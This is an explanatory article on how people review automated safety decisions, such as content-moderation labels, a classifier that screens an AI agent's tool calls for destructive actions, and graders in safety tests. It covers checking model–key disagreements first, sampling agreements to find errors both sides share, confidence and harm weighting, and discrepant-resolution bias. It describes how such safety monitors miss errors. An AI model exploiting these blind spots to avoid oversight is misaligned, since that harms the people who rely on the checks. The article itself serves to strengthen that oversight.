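# Human review of automated safety decisions: checking disagreements first and keeping the verdicts as gold labels

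## What is reviewed, and what a disagreement can show

In human review of automated safety decisions, people check the output of software that decides whether something is safe or allowed. The software is usually a language model or a classifier, a smaller program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It makes far more decisions than reviewers could read, so someone has to choose which ones they see. If reference answers already exist for the same items, one method is to start with the items where the software's decision differs from the reference answer, check a random sample of the rest, and keep the reviewers' decisions as reference answers for later use.

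### Three kinds of decision

A moderation label records whether a piece of content breaks a written policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a policy on dangerous activities for products that teenagers use. Under this policy, a post that calls a blackout challenge wild and funny is labeled INVALID, and a question about why viral challenges injure people is labeled VALID. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the gpt-oss-safeguard model takes the policy and the content together and returns a label with its reasoning.

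When a language model uses tools, for instance to run commands on someone's computer, its actions may need permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for destructive actions such as mass file deletion before the call runs. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* reports that this is now the default setting.

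In a safety test, testers send a model a request for, say, illicit advice, and a second model grades the reply. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard models uses the grade "not_unsafe" for a reply that contains nothing unsafe under the relevant OpenAI policy.

The reviewer does much the same job in these cases, checking the label that the software gave an item under a policy. The stakes differ, though, because a site can restore a post it took down by mistake, while files that an agent deleted may be impossible to recover.

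### The key and its errors

The *key* is the set of reference labels that exist before the review starts. People, a model, or both together may have written them. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the mixed method, which saves a lot of labour, to add toxicity labels to about 10,000 messages that users had typed to a public chatbot. Four researchers first labelled 720 messages as a trial and agreed on 96.11 percent of them. The team then ran an automated toxicity scorer over the data and accepted every message with a very low score (below about 0.04) as non-toxic, with no person reading it. This labelled 4,668 of the 7,599 messages in the first stage. Two annotators read each of the remaining messages and discussed conflicting labels, and the team used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that the annotators had labelled non-toxic.

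On the trial data, the scorer's cut-off missed 1 of 48 toxic messages, which Lin and colleagues thought acceptable. It may be, but the sample is small, and a true miss rate of up to about 11 percent would still fit that result at the usual 95 percent level. Any toxic messages the scorer missed are now labelled "non-toxic" in the key. A later system that misses similar messages will give them the same wrong label, so no disagreement will appear.

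People make mistakes too, and long policies make mistakes more likely. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation under changing policies, attributes part of its human error to small clauses that reverse the correct answer for an image. Answer keys also go out of date. When OpenAI tested its 2025 models on a moderation dataset from 2022, it had to adapt one policy because the rules had changed in between. A key can also contain approvals given out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but a log of the approvals would make a poor key because it would mix real judgements with rubber-stamping (accepting an answer without examining the item).

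*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong in ten popular test sets from across machine learning. This is a lower bound because people checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious.

Safety datasets can appear to have many more label errors. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which two language models argue over whether a response breaks a policy and a third judges the debate. They audited items that the dataset had labelled "safe" but the system had flagged as violations, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. They changed 14.67 percent of the labels in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety preferences, and 14.44 percent in ToxicChat. The audit did not cover label errors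 in the other direction, where the label was "unsafe" and the system's verdict was "safe", which would make these figures too low.

There is also reason to think they are too high. Lin and colleagues labelled the user's message, using a definition of undesired content from earlier research. CourtGuard judges the chatbot's response, using the policies of OpenAI and the industry consortium MLCommons. Some of the ToxicChat labels that were changed may therefore have been correct for the user's message under the original definition. Reviewers need to know which policy a label applied and which part of the item it covered before they can call it wrong.

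### Two labels, four states

A *conflict* is an item on which the automated decision and the key differ, and an *agreement* is an item on which they match. If the only labels are safe and unsafe, and the policy settles which one is correct, then exactly one of the two is wrong in every conflict. In an agreement, both are right or both are wrong. An agreement in which both are wrong is a *shared error*.

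In an invented example, a model makes 10,000 safe-or-unsafe decisions, and an answer key covers all of them. The model and the key disagree on 400 items and agree on 9,600. The key is wrong on 260 of the disagreements, and the model is wrong on the other 140. Both are wrong on 96 of the agreements, or 1 percent.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,504 (agreements) | 260 (conflicts) |
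| Model wrong | 140 (conflicts) | 96 (shared errors) |

The true error rates come from adding up the right-hand column for the key and the bottom row for the model:

- key: (260 + 96) / 10,000 = 3.56 percent
- model: (140 + 96) / 10,000 = 2.36 percent

Let *d* be the share of items on which the model and the key conflict (here 0.04), *q* the share of conflicts in which the key is wrong (0.65), and *s* the share of agreements in which both are wrong (0.01). The key's error rate is *dq* + (1 − *d*)*s*, and the model's is *d*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *d*)*s*.

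Scoring the model against the original key counts all 400 conflicts as model errors and gives an error rate of 4.00 percent, which is too high. Reviewing the conflicts, correcting the key there and scoring the model again gives 140 errors, or 1.40 percent. That rate is too low because the corrected key still contains the 96 errors it shares with the model, and these count as correct answers.

The term (1 − *d*)*s* is the same in both formulas, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The gap in accuracy between key and model is (260 − 140) / 10,000 = 1.20 percentage points, however many errors they share. If the reviewers judge correctly, reviewing only the conflicts therefore shows which side is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either side is.

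The example uses 96 shared errors because it assumes that the key and the model tend to be wrong on the same items. This is likely where a similar model helped write the key, or where an item misleads both people and software. If the errors were independent, we would expect only about 4 shared errors alongside the 260 and 140 one-sided ones.

The share *q* also varies widely between datasets, and 65 percent is on the high side. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of tests of language models' cybersecurity knowledge, flagged the 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. An automated verifier then checked flagged questions against sources and found the key wrong in 23.8 percent of those it checked. So even when at least half of the models agreed on a different answer, the label was usually not shown to be wrong. The audit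 rightly does not treat 23.8 percent as the error rate of the whole benchmark. In the 10,000-decision example, the key is wrong in 65 percent of the conflicts but only 3.56 percent of all items, so confusing the two would overstate the overall error rate by a factor of eighteen.

The rule that exactly one side is wrong holds only when the policy gives an answer. Sometimes it gives none, or the evidence is missing. In the cybersecurity audit, two people rechecked 50 of the verifier's decisions. They confirmed 46, found 2 mistaken, and could not resolve the other 2 from the evidence cited. Labeling an unresolved item "key wrong" or "model wrong" adds noise to both counts.

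### Three or more labels

With a third label, the key and the system can disagree and both be wrong. CourtGuard's judge model scores a response from 1 to 3 on each of two measures, the threat to policy and the practical threat. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. If the key has "safe", the system gives "borderline" and the correct label is "unsafe", showing that the key is wrong does not show that the system is right. When the key and the system agree, they are still either both right or both wrong.

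If there had been three possible labels for each of the 10,000 decisions, the model and the key could disagree and both be wrong. If that happened in 20 of the 260 conflicts where the key was wrong, the model's errors among the conflicts would rise to 160, and its true error rate would rise slightly to 2.56 percent. A reviewer who could only choose between the model's label and the key's could not record that both were wrong in those 20 cases.

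The result also depends on how detailed the compared labels are. *ATBench* (2026) is a collection of records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. The unsafe records also have finer labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. Two reviewers checked every record and a third settled their differences. They revised 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels and 165 of the finer ones. A review of only the safe-or-unsafe labels would have found little to correct and missed the errors in the finer labels.

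### How OpenAI used disagreements in 2023

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) already described comparing a model's labels with experts' labels as a way of writing policies. Policy experts label a small number of examples according to the policy to create a "golden set". GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then study the discrepancies. They can ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, look for the ambiguity in the policy that led to the difference, and rewrite the passage. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy, and can then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model to handle large volumes of content.

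This workflow treats a conflict between the experts' labels and GPT-4's mainly as a sign that the policy is unclear. That made sense at the time because the experts' labels were fairly reliable. The Decoder reported that well-trained moderators beat GPT-4 in every area OpenAI had tested, though often by a small margin, and that lightly trained moderators did about as well as GPT-4. The workflow's weakness is that it misses errors the two share. If the experts and GPT-4 misread a clause in the same way, their labels agree and nobody rewrites the clause.

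*WildGuard* (2024), which introduced a moderation model and a test set of prompts and responses, used disagreements to check the test set's own labels. It took a majority vote among annotators, dropped the items on which no two of them agreed, ran a GPT-4 classifier on the rest, and inspected by hand the items on which GPT-4 and the vote differed.

OpenAI's 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard treats the golden set as the truth and scores the models against it. The models receive several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the model matches the golden label for every policy. The larger model did so on 46.3 percent of items and the smaller on 43.6 percent. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would score about 47 percent. For a review, it is better to treat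 each policy's label as a separate decision, so that the reviewer knows which one is in dispute.

### The steps of a review

A review that is meant to measure the model and repair the key has to allow for the policy, the key and the model each being at fault. In order, the people running it should:

1. Fix one version of the policy, run the automated system on every item that the key covers, and separate the conflicts from the agreements.
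2. Rank the conflicts so that the likeliest and most harmful errors come first, in case time runs out.
3. Draw spot checks from the agreements: items picked at random with a known probability. Without them the 96 shared errors stay invisible.
4. Decide what the reviewers see besides the item and the policy, and at what point they see it.
5. Have the reviewers give a verdict on each item, meaning a final decision with its reason, and set a rule for cases in which reviewers differ or the policy gives no answer.
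6. Test the reviewers while the work goes on, by putting items with a known wrong answer into the queue.
7. Save each verdict with its reason, the policy version and the item's chance of selection, so that it can serve as a gold label, the reference answer for later measurement or training.

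## Ordering the queue so that likely errors come first

Suppose the reviewers in the 10,000-decision example have time for 400 items. They find 260 errors in the key if they read the 400 conflicts, but should expect to find only about 14 in 400 items picked at random, because the key is wrong on 3.56 percent of all items. The gain for model errors is similar: they find 140 in the conflicts and should expect about 9 in a random 400.

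The example assumes a rather inaccurate key. If the key were wrong in 23.8 percent of the conflicts, as in the cybersecurity audit, the 400 conflicts would contain 95 key errors, while a random sample of 400 items would contain about 8. Reading the conflicts first therefore finds more errors even when the key is usually right in them. This comparison does not show how to order the conflicts themselves or which errors never reach the front of the queue.

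### The error-capture curve

One can compare two ways of ordering a queue by counting how many of the errors each brings forward. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) defines this measure for software that classifies maintenance and safety records. For a ranking rule *h* and a budget *b*, the fraction of items that people can read, *C*<sub>h</sub>(*b*) is the share of all errors that are in the top-ranked fraction *b* of items. The error-capture curve plots *C*<sub>h</sub>(*b*) against *b*.

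Random order gives a straight diagonal, since reading 10 percent of the items finds about 10 percent of the errors. A perfect order puts every error first, so its curve reaches 100 percent once the share of items read equals the error rate.

In the 10,000-decision example, the conflicts make up 4 percent of the decisions, and reading them first catches 260 of the 356 key errors, or 73 percent. The other 96 are scattered among the 9,600 agreements, which the rule doesn't rank, so reviewers find only about one more error per hundred agreements they read. Getting from 73 to 90 percent would take roughly 6,000 more readings.

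Drawing the curve requires the total number of errors, which researchers know when they test a ranking on fully checked data. A team partway through a review must estimate it from a random sample of the agreements.

### Plain conflict

The simplest rule puts every conflict ahead of every agreement and leaves each group in random order. It needs only the two labels. How well it works depends on what the conflicts contain, which Ihshaish and colleagues examined in repair records from GE Aerospace. Their software used technicians' reports about a cockpit display to predict which parts the workshop had replaced. The reference labels came from the record of parts transactions. Reviewers checked all 168 items where the prediction and reference label differed. They attributed 35 to model errors and 126 to a mismatch between the technician's text and the transaction. The other 7 were faults that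 none of the four labels covered.

The key is probably wrong in fewer than 75 percent of conflicts. A transaction can correctly record what the workshop replaced even if the technician's text points to a different part. The reviewers also saw the prediction and the key alongside the text, which may have biased them towards the prediction.

Some teams put agreements in the queue as well. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) started from about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages at Duolingo, a language-learning company. Annotators had marked what the texts implied about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. The first guidelines were vague, so the team rewrote them with the help of a language model and had a model label a subset under the new wording. They then drew about two conflicts for every agreement, and one trained annotator for each of 11 languages relabelled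 the sample.

With the same mix, the 400 readings in the 10,000-decision example would cover 267 conflicts and 133 agreements. Reviewers would find about 175 key errors instead of 260. In return, they would check some of the agreements, and they could not assume that every item in the queue is in dispute.

Many of the labels in *WhoSaidIt* conflicted with the model because the definition had changed. Under the new guidelines, for example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counts as evidence that the speaker is vegetarian. The labels changed much more in some languages than in others. For the labels "male" and "female", agreement between old and new labels (measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian and below 0.1 in English and Chinese. A team that relabels several languages or policies could therefore read a small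 batch of conflicts from each before it divides the budget.

### Weighting conflicts by the model's confidence

A conflict in which the model gives its own label a probability of 99 percent is more suspicious than one at 51 percent, so reviewers can sort the conflicts by that probability, highest first. However, a model trained on the key may have memorised the wrong labels along with the right ones. Many models also tend to give higher probabilities when they predict one label than when they predict another, so ranking both on a single scale is misleading.

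Confident learning, a method that Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, addresses both. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into several parts. Train a model on all parts but one, and use it to predict label probabilities for the part left out. Repeat until every item has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each label *j*, take the items that the key labels *j* and average their predicted probabilities of *j*. This average is the threshold *t*<sub>j</sub>.
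3. For each item, find the labels whose predicted probability reaches their own threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items in a table with the key's label in the rows and the label from step 3 in the columns. Items off the diagonal are suspected key errors.

Suppose a model gives "safe" an average probability of 0.95 on items that the key labels safe, and gives "unsafe" an average of only 0.40 on items that the key labels unsafe. Confident learning uses these averages as thresholds. One item has the key label "unsafe", and the model puts 0.80 on "safe". The model and key disagree, but the method does not flag the item because 0.80 is below the threshold for "safe". Another item has the key label "safe", and the model puts 0.55 on "safe" and 0.45 on "unsafe". The model and key agree, but the method flags the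 item because 0.45 is above the threshold for "unsafe" and 0.55 is well below the one for "safe". The method can therefore catch some errors that the model and key share, which a list of disagreements would miss.

The list of suspected errors from the table still needs an order. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two options. One takes the items in each class whose key label has the lowest probability. The other takes the items most likely to belong to a specific other class. The second is useful in a safety review if one direction of error matters more, such as violations labeled safe in the key.

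Confident learning does well when most labels are right. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at several known rates of wrong labels. Given a random wrong label and a random right one, the method ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 96.7 to 99.8 percent of the time. When about 20 percent of the labels were wrong, its precision was 0.76, so roughly one in four of the labels it flagged was correct. It also required training the model four more times, which takes little compute for a small classifier but is infeasible for most large language models.

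### A judge with no training on the key

A general-purpose language model can check the labels if it reads the item and the rules afresh. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every human is mortal". Two reviewers trained in logic checked the formulas, which serve as the answer key, in 275 entries of FOLIO and 100 of MALLS, and found about 42 percent of them wrong in each dataset.

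For the ranking, a language model received the sentence, the permitted symbols and the existing formula. It answered "yes" if the formula was right, "no" if it was wrong, and "?" if it was unsure or the sentence was ambiguous. With a "no" or a "?" it also proposed a replacement. Brunello and colleagues then compared the resulting formula, original or replacement, with the reviewers' corrected version:

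| Model's answer | Resulting formula correct |
|---|---|
| yes | 93.3% |
| no | 51.4% |
| ? | 28.3% |

These are averages over three models and three datasets. The third dataset was a control with no errors, so any original formula a model accepted there was correct, which somewhat inflates the figure for "yes". Gemma 4, the best of the three models, still beat that figure on FOLIO and MALLS, where its "yes" group covered about half the data and was more than 97 percent accurate.

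The order of the queue is based on the figures in the table. Reviewers start with answers that the software could not parse, then read the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. Doubtful items come before those that the model called wrong because the figures describe the formula after the model's repair, and about half of the "no" items had a good formula by then. A team that uses the model only to find errors, and ignores its repairs, might do better to read the "no" items first.

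To measure the gain, Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who perfectly corrects every item they read. With Gemma 4, 90 percent of FOLIO was correct after the reviewer had read 20 percent of it, and 90 percent of MALLS was correct after 5 percent. With the original formulas in random order, the reviewer had to read 76 percent of each dataset to reach the same level.

That comparison changes both the reading order and the formulas themselves, because the model had already repaired many of them before the review began. When the model wrote all the formulas from scratch and the simulated reviewer took them in random order, reviewing 61 percent of FOLIO and 29 percent of MALLS was enough. The repairs alone therefore account for a good part of the saving, at least on MALLS. The simulated reviewer also never makes mistakes, unlike real reviewers.

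Prompts that told the model to assume a fault, or to answer "?" whenever in doubt, produced significantly worse rankings than neutral prompts, presumably because they sent too many correct formulas to the front. Putting the longest sentences or formulas first requires no model and brought some errors forward, but it did much worse than the judge. Applying the model's repairs without review corrupted up to 5 percent of the error-free control data, which is a good reason to have the judge order the queue and leave the changes to people.

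### Conflict among several models

With more than one model, reviewers can rank items by how many models' labels differ from the key, and put first those where the models also give the same alternative label. The cybersecurity audit used a version of this rule to flag questions.

Extra models help only if they make different mistakes. In the 10,000-decision example, the model wrongly contradicts a correct key on 140 items, or about 1.5 percent of the items on which the key is right. If three models each did so independently at that rate, all three would contradict a correct key about three times in a million, and a unanimous conflict would almost always mean a key error. If all three made the same mistakes, the second and third would add nothing, and the same 140 items would top the queue with three votes each. Real models share some of their mistakes, and models with the same developer or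 shared training data probably share more.

### Ranking without a key

Without an answer key, there are no conflicts to put first, but the model's confidence can still order the queue. Hu tested this for content moderation in *Safety-Flag*. The test set drew about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Each model chose whether to flag an item, and Hu used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Hu then measured the error rate on the more confident half of the items, which would be left to the model while people reviewed the rest.

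Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, made errors on 17.3 percent of all items and on 8.4 percent of the half it was more confident about. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model of similar size, the rates were 32.2 and 24.7 percent. These figures convert into error capture. If *r*<sub>0</sub> is the error rate on all items and *r*<sub>b</sub> the rate on the items that nobody reviews, then

*C*(*b*) = 1 − (1 − *b*) *r*<sub>b</sub> / *r*<sub>0</sub>.

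Reviewing the least confident half of the decisions catches 76 percent of Gemma's errors and 62 percent of OLMo's, compared with 50 percent for random order. For OLMo, this is only slightly better than random, and nearly a quarter of the unreviewed decisions are still wrong.

Hu's results show that a model whose stated confidence is accurate does not necessarily order the queue well. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking but gained the least from review. A standard correction called temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by one fitted number, cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It could not improve the queue because it leaves the items in the same order.

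Hu also found that, for all six general-purpose models, the probability of the chosen option ranked errors better than a confidence score from 1 to 10 written by the model. Agreement among five sampled answers did less well. The written score is still useful where a provider does not release probabilities.

This kind of queue leaves confident errors until last, and there can be many. Hu's models averaged 94 percent confidence but only 74 percent accuracy. A second model can help because it may be right on some items where the first is confidently wrong. Ihshaish and colleagues compared the two approaches on reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The models had to decide whether a safety analyst had classed the aircraft itself as the main problem. One model read the account by the person who filed the report, and another read the analyst's short synopsis of the same case. The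 table gives the share of the synopsis model's errors that each order captured, as a range over three training runs.

| Budget | Random order (expected) | Least confident first | Disagreements first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19–20% | 24–26% |
| 11% | 11% | 38–39% | 43–45% |
| 20% | 20% | 58–60% | 64–66% |
| 30% | 30% | 73–74% | 78–79% |

Putting disagreements first caught more errors than the other order at every review budget from 1 to 30 percent, usually by about five percentage points. Both orders did far better than a random order.

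The two models disagreed on 11.3 percent of cases, so reviewers who read 11 percent of cases, as in that row of the table, would have seen nearly all the disagreements but missed more than half of the errors. When the models agreed, they were right 93.1 percent of the time, so both were wrong on about 6 percent of all cases.

Several things limit how well these numbers apply to a safety review. They measure a model's errors against an answer key that the researchers took as correct. The researchers built the dataset so that half the cases were positive, and they made the comparison after seeing other results. The analyst who wrote a case's synopsis also assigned its label. The two models read different texts about each case, so their errors probably differed more than those of two moderation models reading the same post would. Five points is a small gain if the second model is expensive to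 run.

### Weighting by harm

The rules so far treat every error as equally bad. In safety work, a missed violation often does more harm than a false alarm, so the most likely error is not always the one to look for first. A simple fix is to multiply the probability that the automated decision is wrong by the severity of that kind of error, and sort by the product.

Suppose that in 100 of the 400 conflicts the system allowed an item labeled a violation in the key, and that it was wrong on 25 of them. In the other 300 it blocked an item labeled harmless, and it was wrong on 115. That makes 140 model errors, as before. A reviewer who has time for 100 items and wants to find the most errors should read blocked items, where 38 percent of the decisions are wrong, and would find about 38 errors. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the 25 misses among the allowed items do as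 much harm as 250 false alarms, so the reviewer should read the allowed items first. The allowed items should come first whenever a miss does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

Nobody knows the two error rates in advance, but reading a few dozen conflicts of each kind gives a usable estimate. Whoever owns the policy should decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For an agent's actions, this weighting may need to vary from item to item, since wrongly allowing a mass deletion is much worse than wrongly allowing an agent to create a spare folder.

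Calibration matters here because the rule multiplies each probability by the harm, so the order depends on the size of the probabilities as well as their rank. A model that is overconfident in one direction will distort the order. A team that weights by harm should first correct the probabilities, or else use error rates measured on groups of items, as in the example.

Hu uses a similar formula to choose between models. If π is the share of content that is harmful and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the expected cost per item is

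*R* = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + πλ × miss rate.

OLMo wrongly flags 9.8 percent of benign items and misses 54.1 percent of harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model, the rates are 18.6 and 8.7 percent. If a tenth of the content is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo has the lower weighted error per item, at 0.14 against 0.18 for Qwen. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo's weighted error rises to 0.63 and Qwen's only to 0.25. The relative weight of the two errors can therefore change which model looks better, and it also affects which items people read, even when nobody has written it down.

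### Errors that the model has learned from the key

Ranking by conflict fails to put an error first when the model makes the same mistake as the key. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, argue that this is likely when the model learned from the key. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, which the original release did not define. Larson and Leach wrote definitions, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. About 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong, including 1.5 percent of those for résumés and 31.3 percent of those for letters.

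Confident learning and similar methods check each label against the predictions of a model trained on the labels under audit. That works if errors are rare or scattered. In RVL-CDIP, the errors follow patterns that recur in the training, validation and test data. A model trained on such labels learns the errors as if they were correct, and Larson and Leach report that it assigns high confidence to the wrong labels. Confident learning holds out part of the data, but this does not help because the same patterns appear in every part.

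The clearest case is a placeholder page with the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which belongs to none of the 16 categories. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, and the key labels 375 of them "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for every one of the 54 placeholder pages in the test data. The key had the same wrong label for 43 of these pages, so checking for disagreements would have missed them. The other 11 had different labels in the key, so the predictions conflicted with it, but the models were still wrong. A reviewer who counted votes would have seen 45 models against the key and might well have replaced the label with another wrong one.

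The argument applies less well to some of the other errors. Among the pages labelled "letter" were 3,253 that were really memos, but the memo category holds about 23,000 correctly labelled memos. A model that classified pages by their appearance should label most of the misfiled ones as memos too, which would conflict with the dataset's labels. To repeat the wrong label, it would need some other feature that sets the misfiled pages apart. The litigation codes stamped on about 92 percent of RVL-CDIP's pages may be such a feature. A classifier given only features of these codes matched the dataset's label 69 percent of the time. A model that relies on the codes could reproduce the archive's filing, including its mistakes.

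Checking disagreements first can leave errors low in the queue when most items that look alike to the model have the wrong label. This can happen even in a dataset with few errors overall. It would happen in ToxicChat, for example, if the toxic messages that its automated scorer missed shared a style.

Ranking can still work when the error rate is high. It worked on FOLIO and MALLS, where the key was wrong on about 42 percent of items, four times the rate in RVL-CDIP. The judges there were general-purpose models that were given a description of the task and had not been trained on the faulty formulas. This is a reason for a safety review to prefer a model given the written policy over a classifier trained on past decisions. A model given the policy can still misread it in a way that matches errors in the key.

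Brunello and colleagues advise checking the ranking on a small calibration set before using it on new data or with a new model. To do this, people label a random sample without regard to the ranking and then see where in the queue the errors fall. At the error rate in the 10,000-decision example, 300 random items would contain about 11 key errors. If 8 of them are conflicts, the ranking is working, and if only 1 is, something is badly wrong. Eleven errors are too few, though, to choose between two decent rankings. A random sample also catches errors that a model has learned. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues read 16,000 randomly chosen RVL-CDIP training pages and estimated an error rate of 8.1 percent. When people later read the whole training set, the comparable figure was 9.0 percent.

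## Sampling the agreements to find the errors both sides share

In the 10,000-decision example, reviewing only the conflicts makes the model's error rate look like 1.40 percent instead of 2.36. The distortion can be much larger for the share of violations that the model misses, which is often the figure a safety team most needs. Suppose that both labels are "safe" in 9,000 of the agreements and "unsafe" in 600, and that 90 of the 96 shared errors are violations that both sides missed. With the split of conflicts used earlier for weighting by harm, there are 894 real violations:

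- 594 that both the model and the key caught
- 185 that only the model caught
- 25 that only the key caught
- 90 that neither caught

The model misses 115 of the 894, or 12.9 percent. When reviewers check only the disagreements, it seems to miss 25 of 810, or 3.1 percent.

### Discrepant resolution in medical testing

Medical statisticians have argued about this problem for decades under the name *discrepant resolution*. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises manufacturers against the practice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In the FDA's example, a manufacturer compares a new test with an older one that also makes mistakes. When the two disagree, a more reliable third test, the resolver, decides which is right. The older test corresponds to the key, the new test to the model, and the resolver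 to the human reviewer.

The example has 220 people, and the last two columns give the truth about them:

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive. The new test is positive for 44 of the 51 people with the condition, so its sensitivity is 86.3 percent.

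The manufacturer runs the resolver only on the nine people in the middle, so it does not know the truth for the first and last rows. The resolver agrees with the new test in eight of the nine cases, so the manufacturer changes the older test's result in those eight and leaves the 211 agreements unchanged. The corrected reference now has 46 positives, and the new test is positive for 45 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 97.8 percent. This calculation leaves out the six people with the condition whom both tests missed, and it counts the one healthy person whom both tests called positive as a success.

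In this example, the correction made the estimate worse. Before the correction, 40 of the 44 people who tested positive on the older test also tested positive on the new one. That is 90.9 percent, which is closer to 86.3 percent than the corrected estimate is.

If the reviewers judge perfectly, correcting the key brings the overall error rate closer to the truth only when they find more than twice as many key errors among the conflicts as there are shared errors. In the 10,000-decision example the numbers are 260 and 96, so the corrected rate of 1.40 percent is closer to the truth than the original 4.00 percent. In the FDA's example they are 8 and 7, so the original figure is closer. Correction raises the new test's apparent agreement with the reference from 95.9 to 99.5 percent, while its true accuracy is 96.4 percent. A team cannot tell which case it is in without checking some of the agreements.

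This procedure can only raise apparent agreement, because it can turn conflicts into agreements but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling conflicts by coin flip would raise it. Of the 400 conflicts, about 200 would be decided in the model's favor, and its apparent error rate would fall from 4 to 2 percent.

The FDA says an estimate is unbiased only if the resolver is a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing the truth, and checks at least some of the agreements. In one design the FDA describes, the reference standard is applied to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements. The FDA warns that the ordinary formulas for sensitivity give the wrong answer for this design because they don't account for the different sampling rates.

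The first condition is hard to meet when the resolver is a person reading a policy. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 1 percent of correct labels. In a sample of 300 agreements with 3 real errors, they would report about 6 errors, and the estimate for all 9,600 agreements would double from 96 to about 190. So a second person should check every label a reviewer overturns in the sample.

The FDA also says that resolving only the disagreements shows which test is right more often, but not how much more often. This is compatible with the earlier calculation that the gap between model and key is 1.20 percentage points however many errors they share. That gap is a difference, while the FDA's objection concerns the ratio between the two tests' errors and results in other populations. In its example, the older test is wrong in eight conflicts and the new one in one, a gap of seven people, or 3.2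 percentage points. The ratio of eight to one is misleading because both tests are also wrong about seven other people, which makes the totals 15 and 8. The gap could also change in a population where more or fewer people have the condition.

*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, a 1998 analysis, partly defended discrepant resolution. Under conditions typical of comparing a sensitive new chlamydia test with cell culture, it found that the method's bias in *specificity*, the share of uninfected people who test negative, was small and usually less than the bias from trusting culture alone. The FDA's example shows the same pattern, with a true specificity of 99.4 percent, an estimate of 97.2 from comparison with the older test, and an estimate of 100 from the corrected table. But the accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether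 culture ever gave false positives. By analogy, reviewing only conflicts may, when violations are rare, give a tolerable estimate of how often a moderation system flags harmless content, but it is a poor way to estimate how many violations the system misses.

### Estimating the shared errors

The FDA's design treats the conflicts and the agreements as two strata, which are groups that a team samples at different rates. In the 10,000-decision example, reviewers read all 400 conflicts and a random 300 of the 9,600 agreements. If they find *x* shared errors in a sample of *n* agreements, they estimate the share of agreements that are wrong, *s*, as *x*/*n*. The model's estimated error rate is then

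*d*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *d*) *x*/*n*.

Suppose the reviewers find 3 errors in the sample. Each sampled agreement stands for 32 in the full set, so 3 errors imply about 96. Adding the 140 model errors from the conflicts gives 236, or an error rate of 2.36 percent for the model. Adding the 260 key errors instead gives 3.56 percent for the key. Dividing the 143 model errors found by the 700 items read would give 20.4 percent, which is far too high because the reviewers read every conflict but only one agreement in 32.

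Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The textbook 95 percent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −12 to 204 shared errors, and a negative count is impossible. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval works better with small counts. Its lower end is the error rate at which a sample of 300 would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing three or more errors. Its upper end is the rate at which the sample would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing three or fewer. For 3 errors in 300, the ends are 0.21 and 2.89 percent, or roughly 20 to 280 shared errors among the 9,600.

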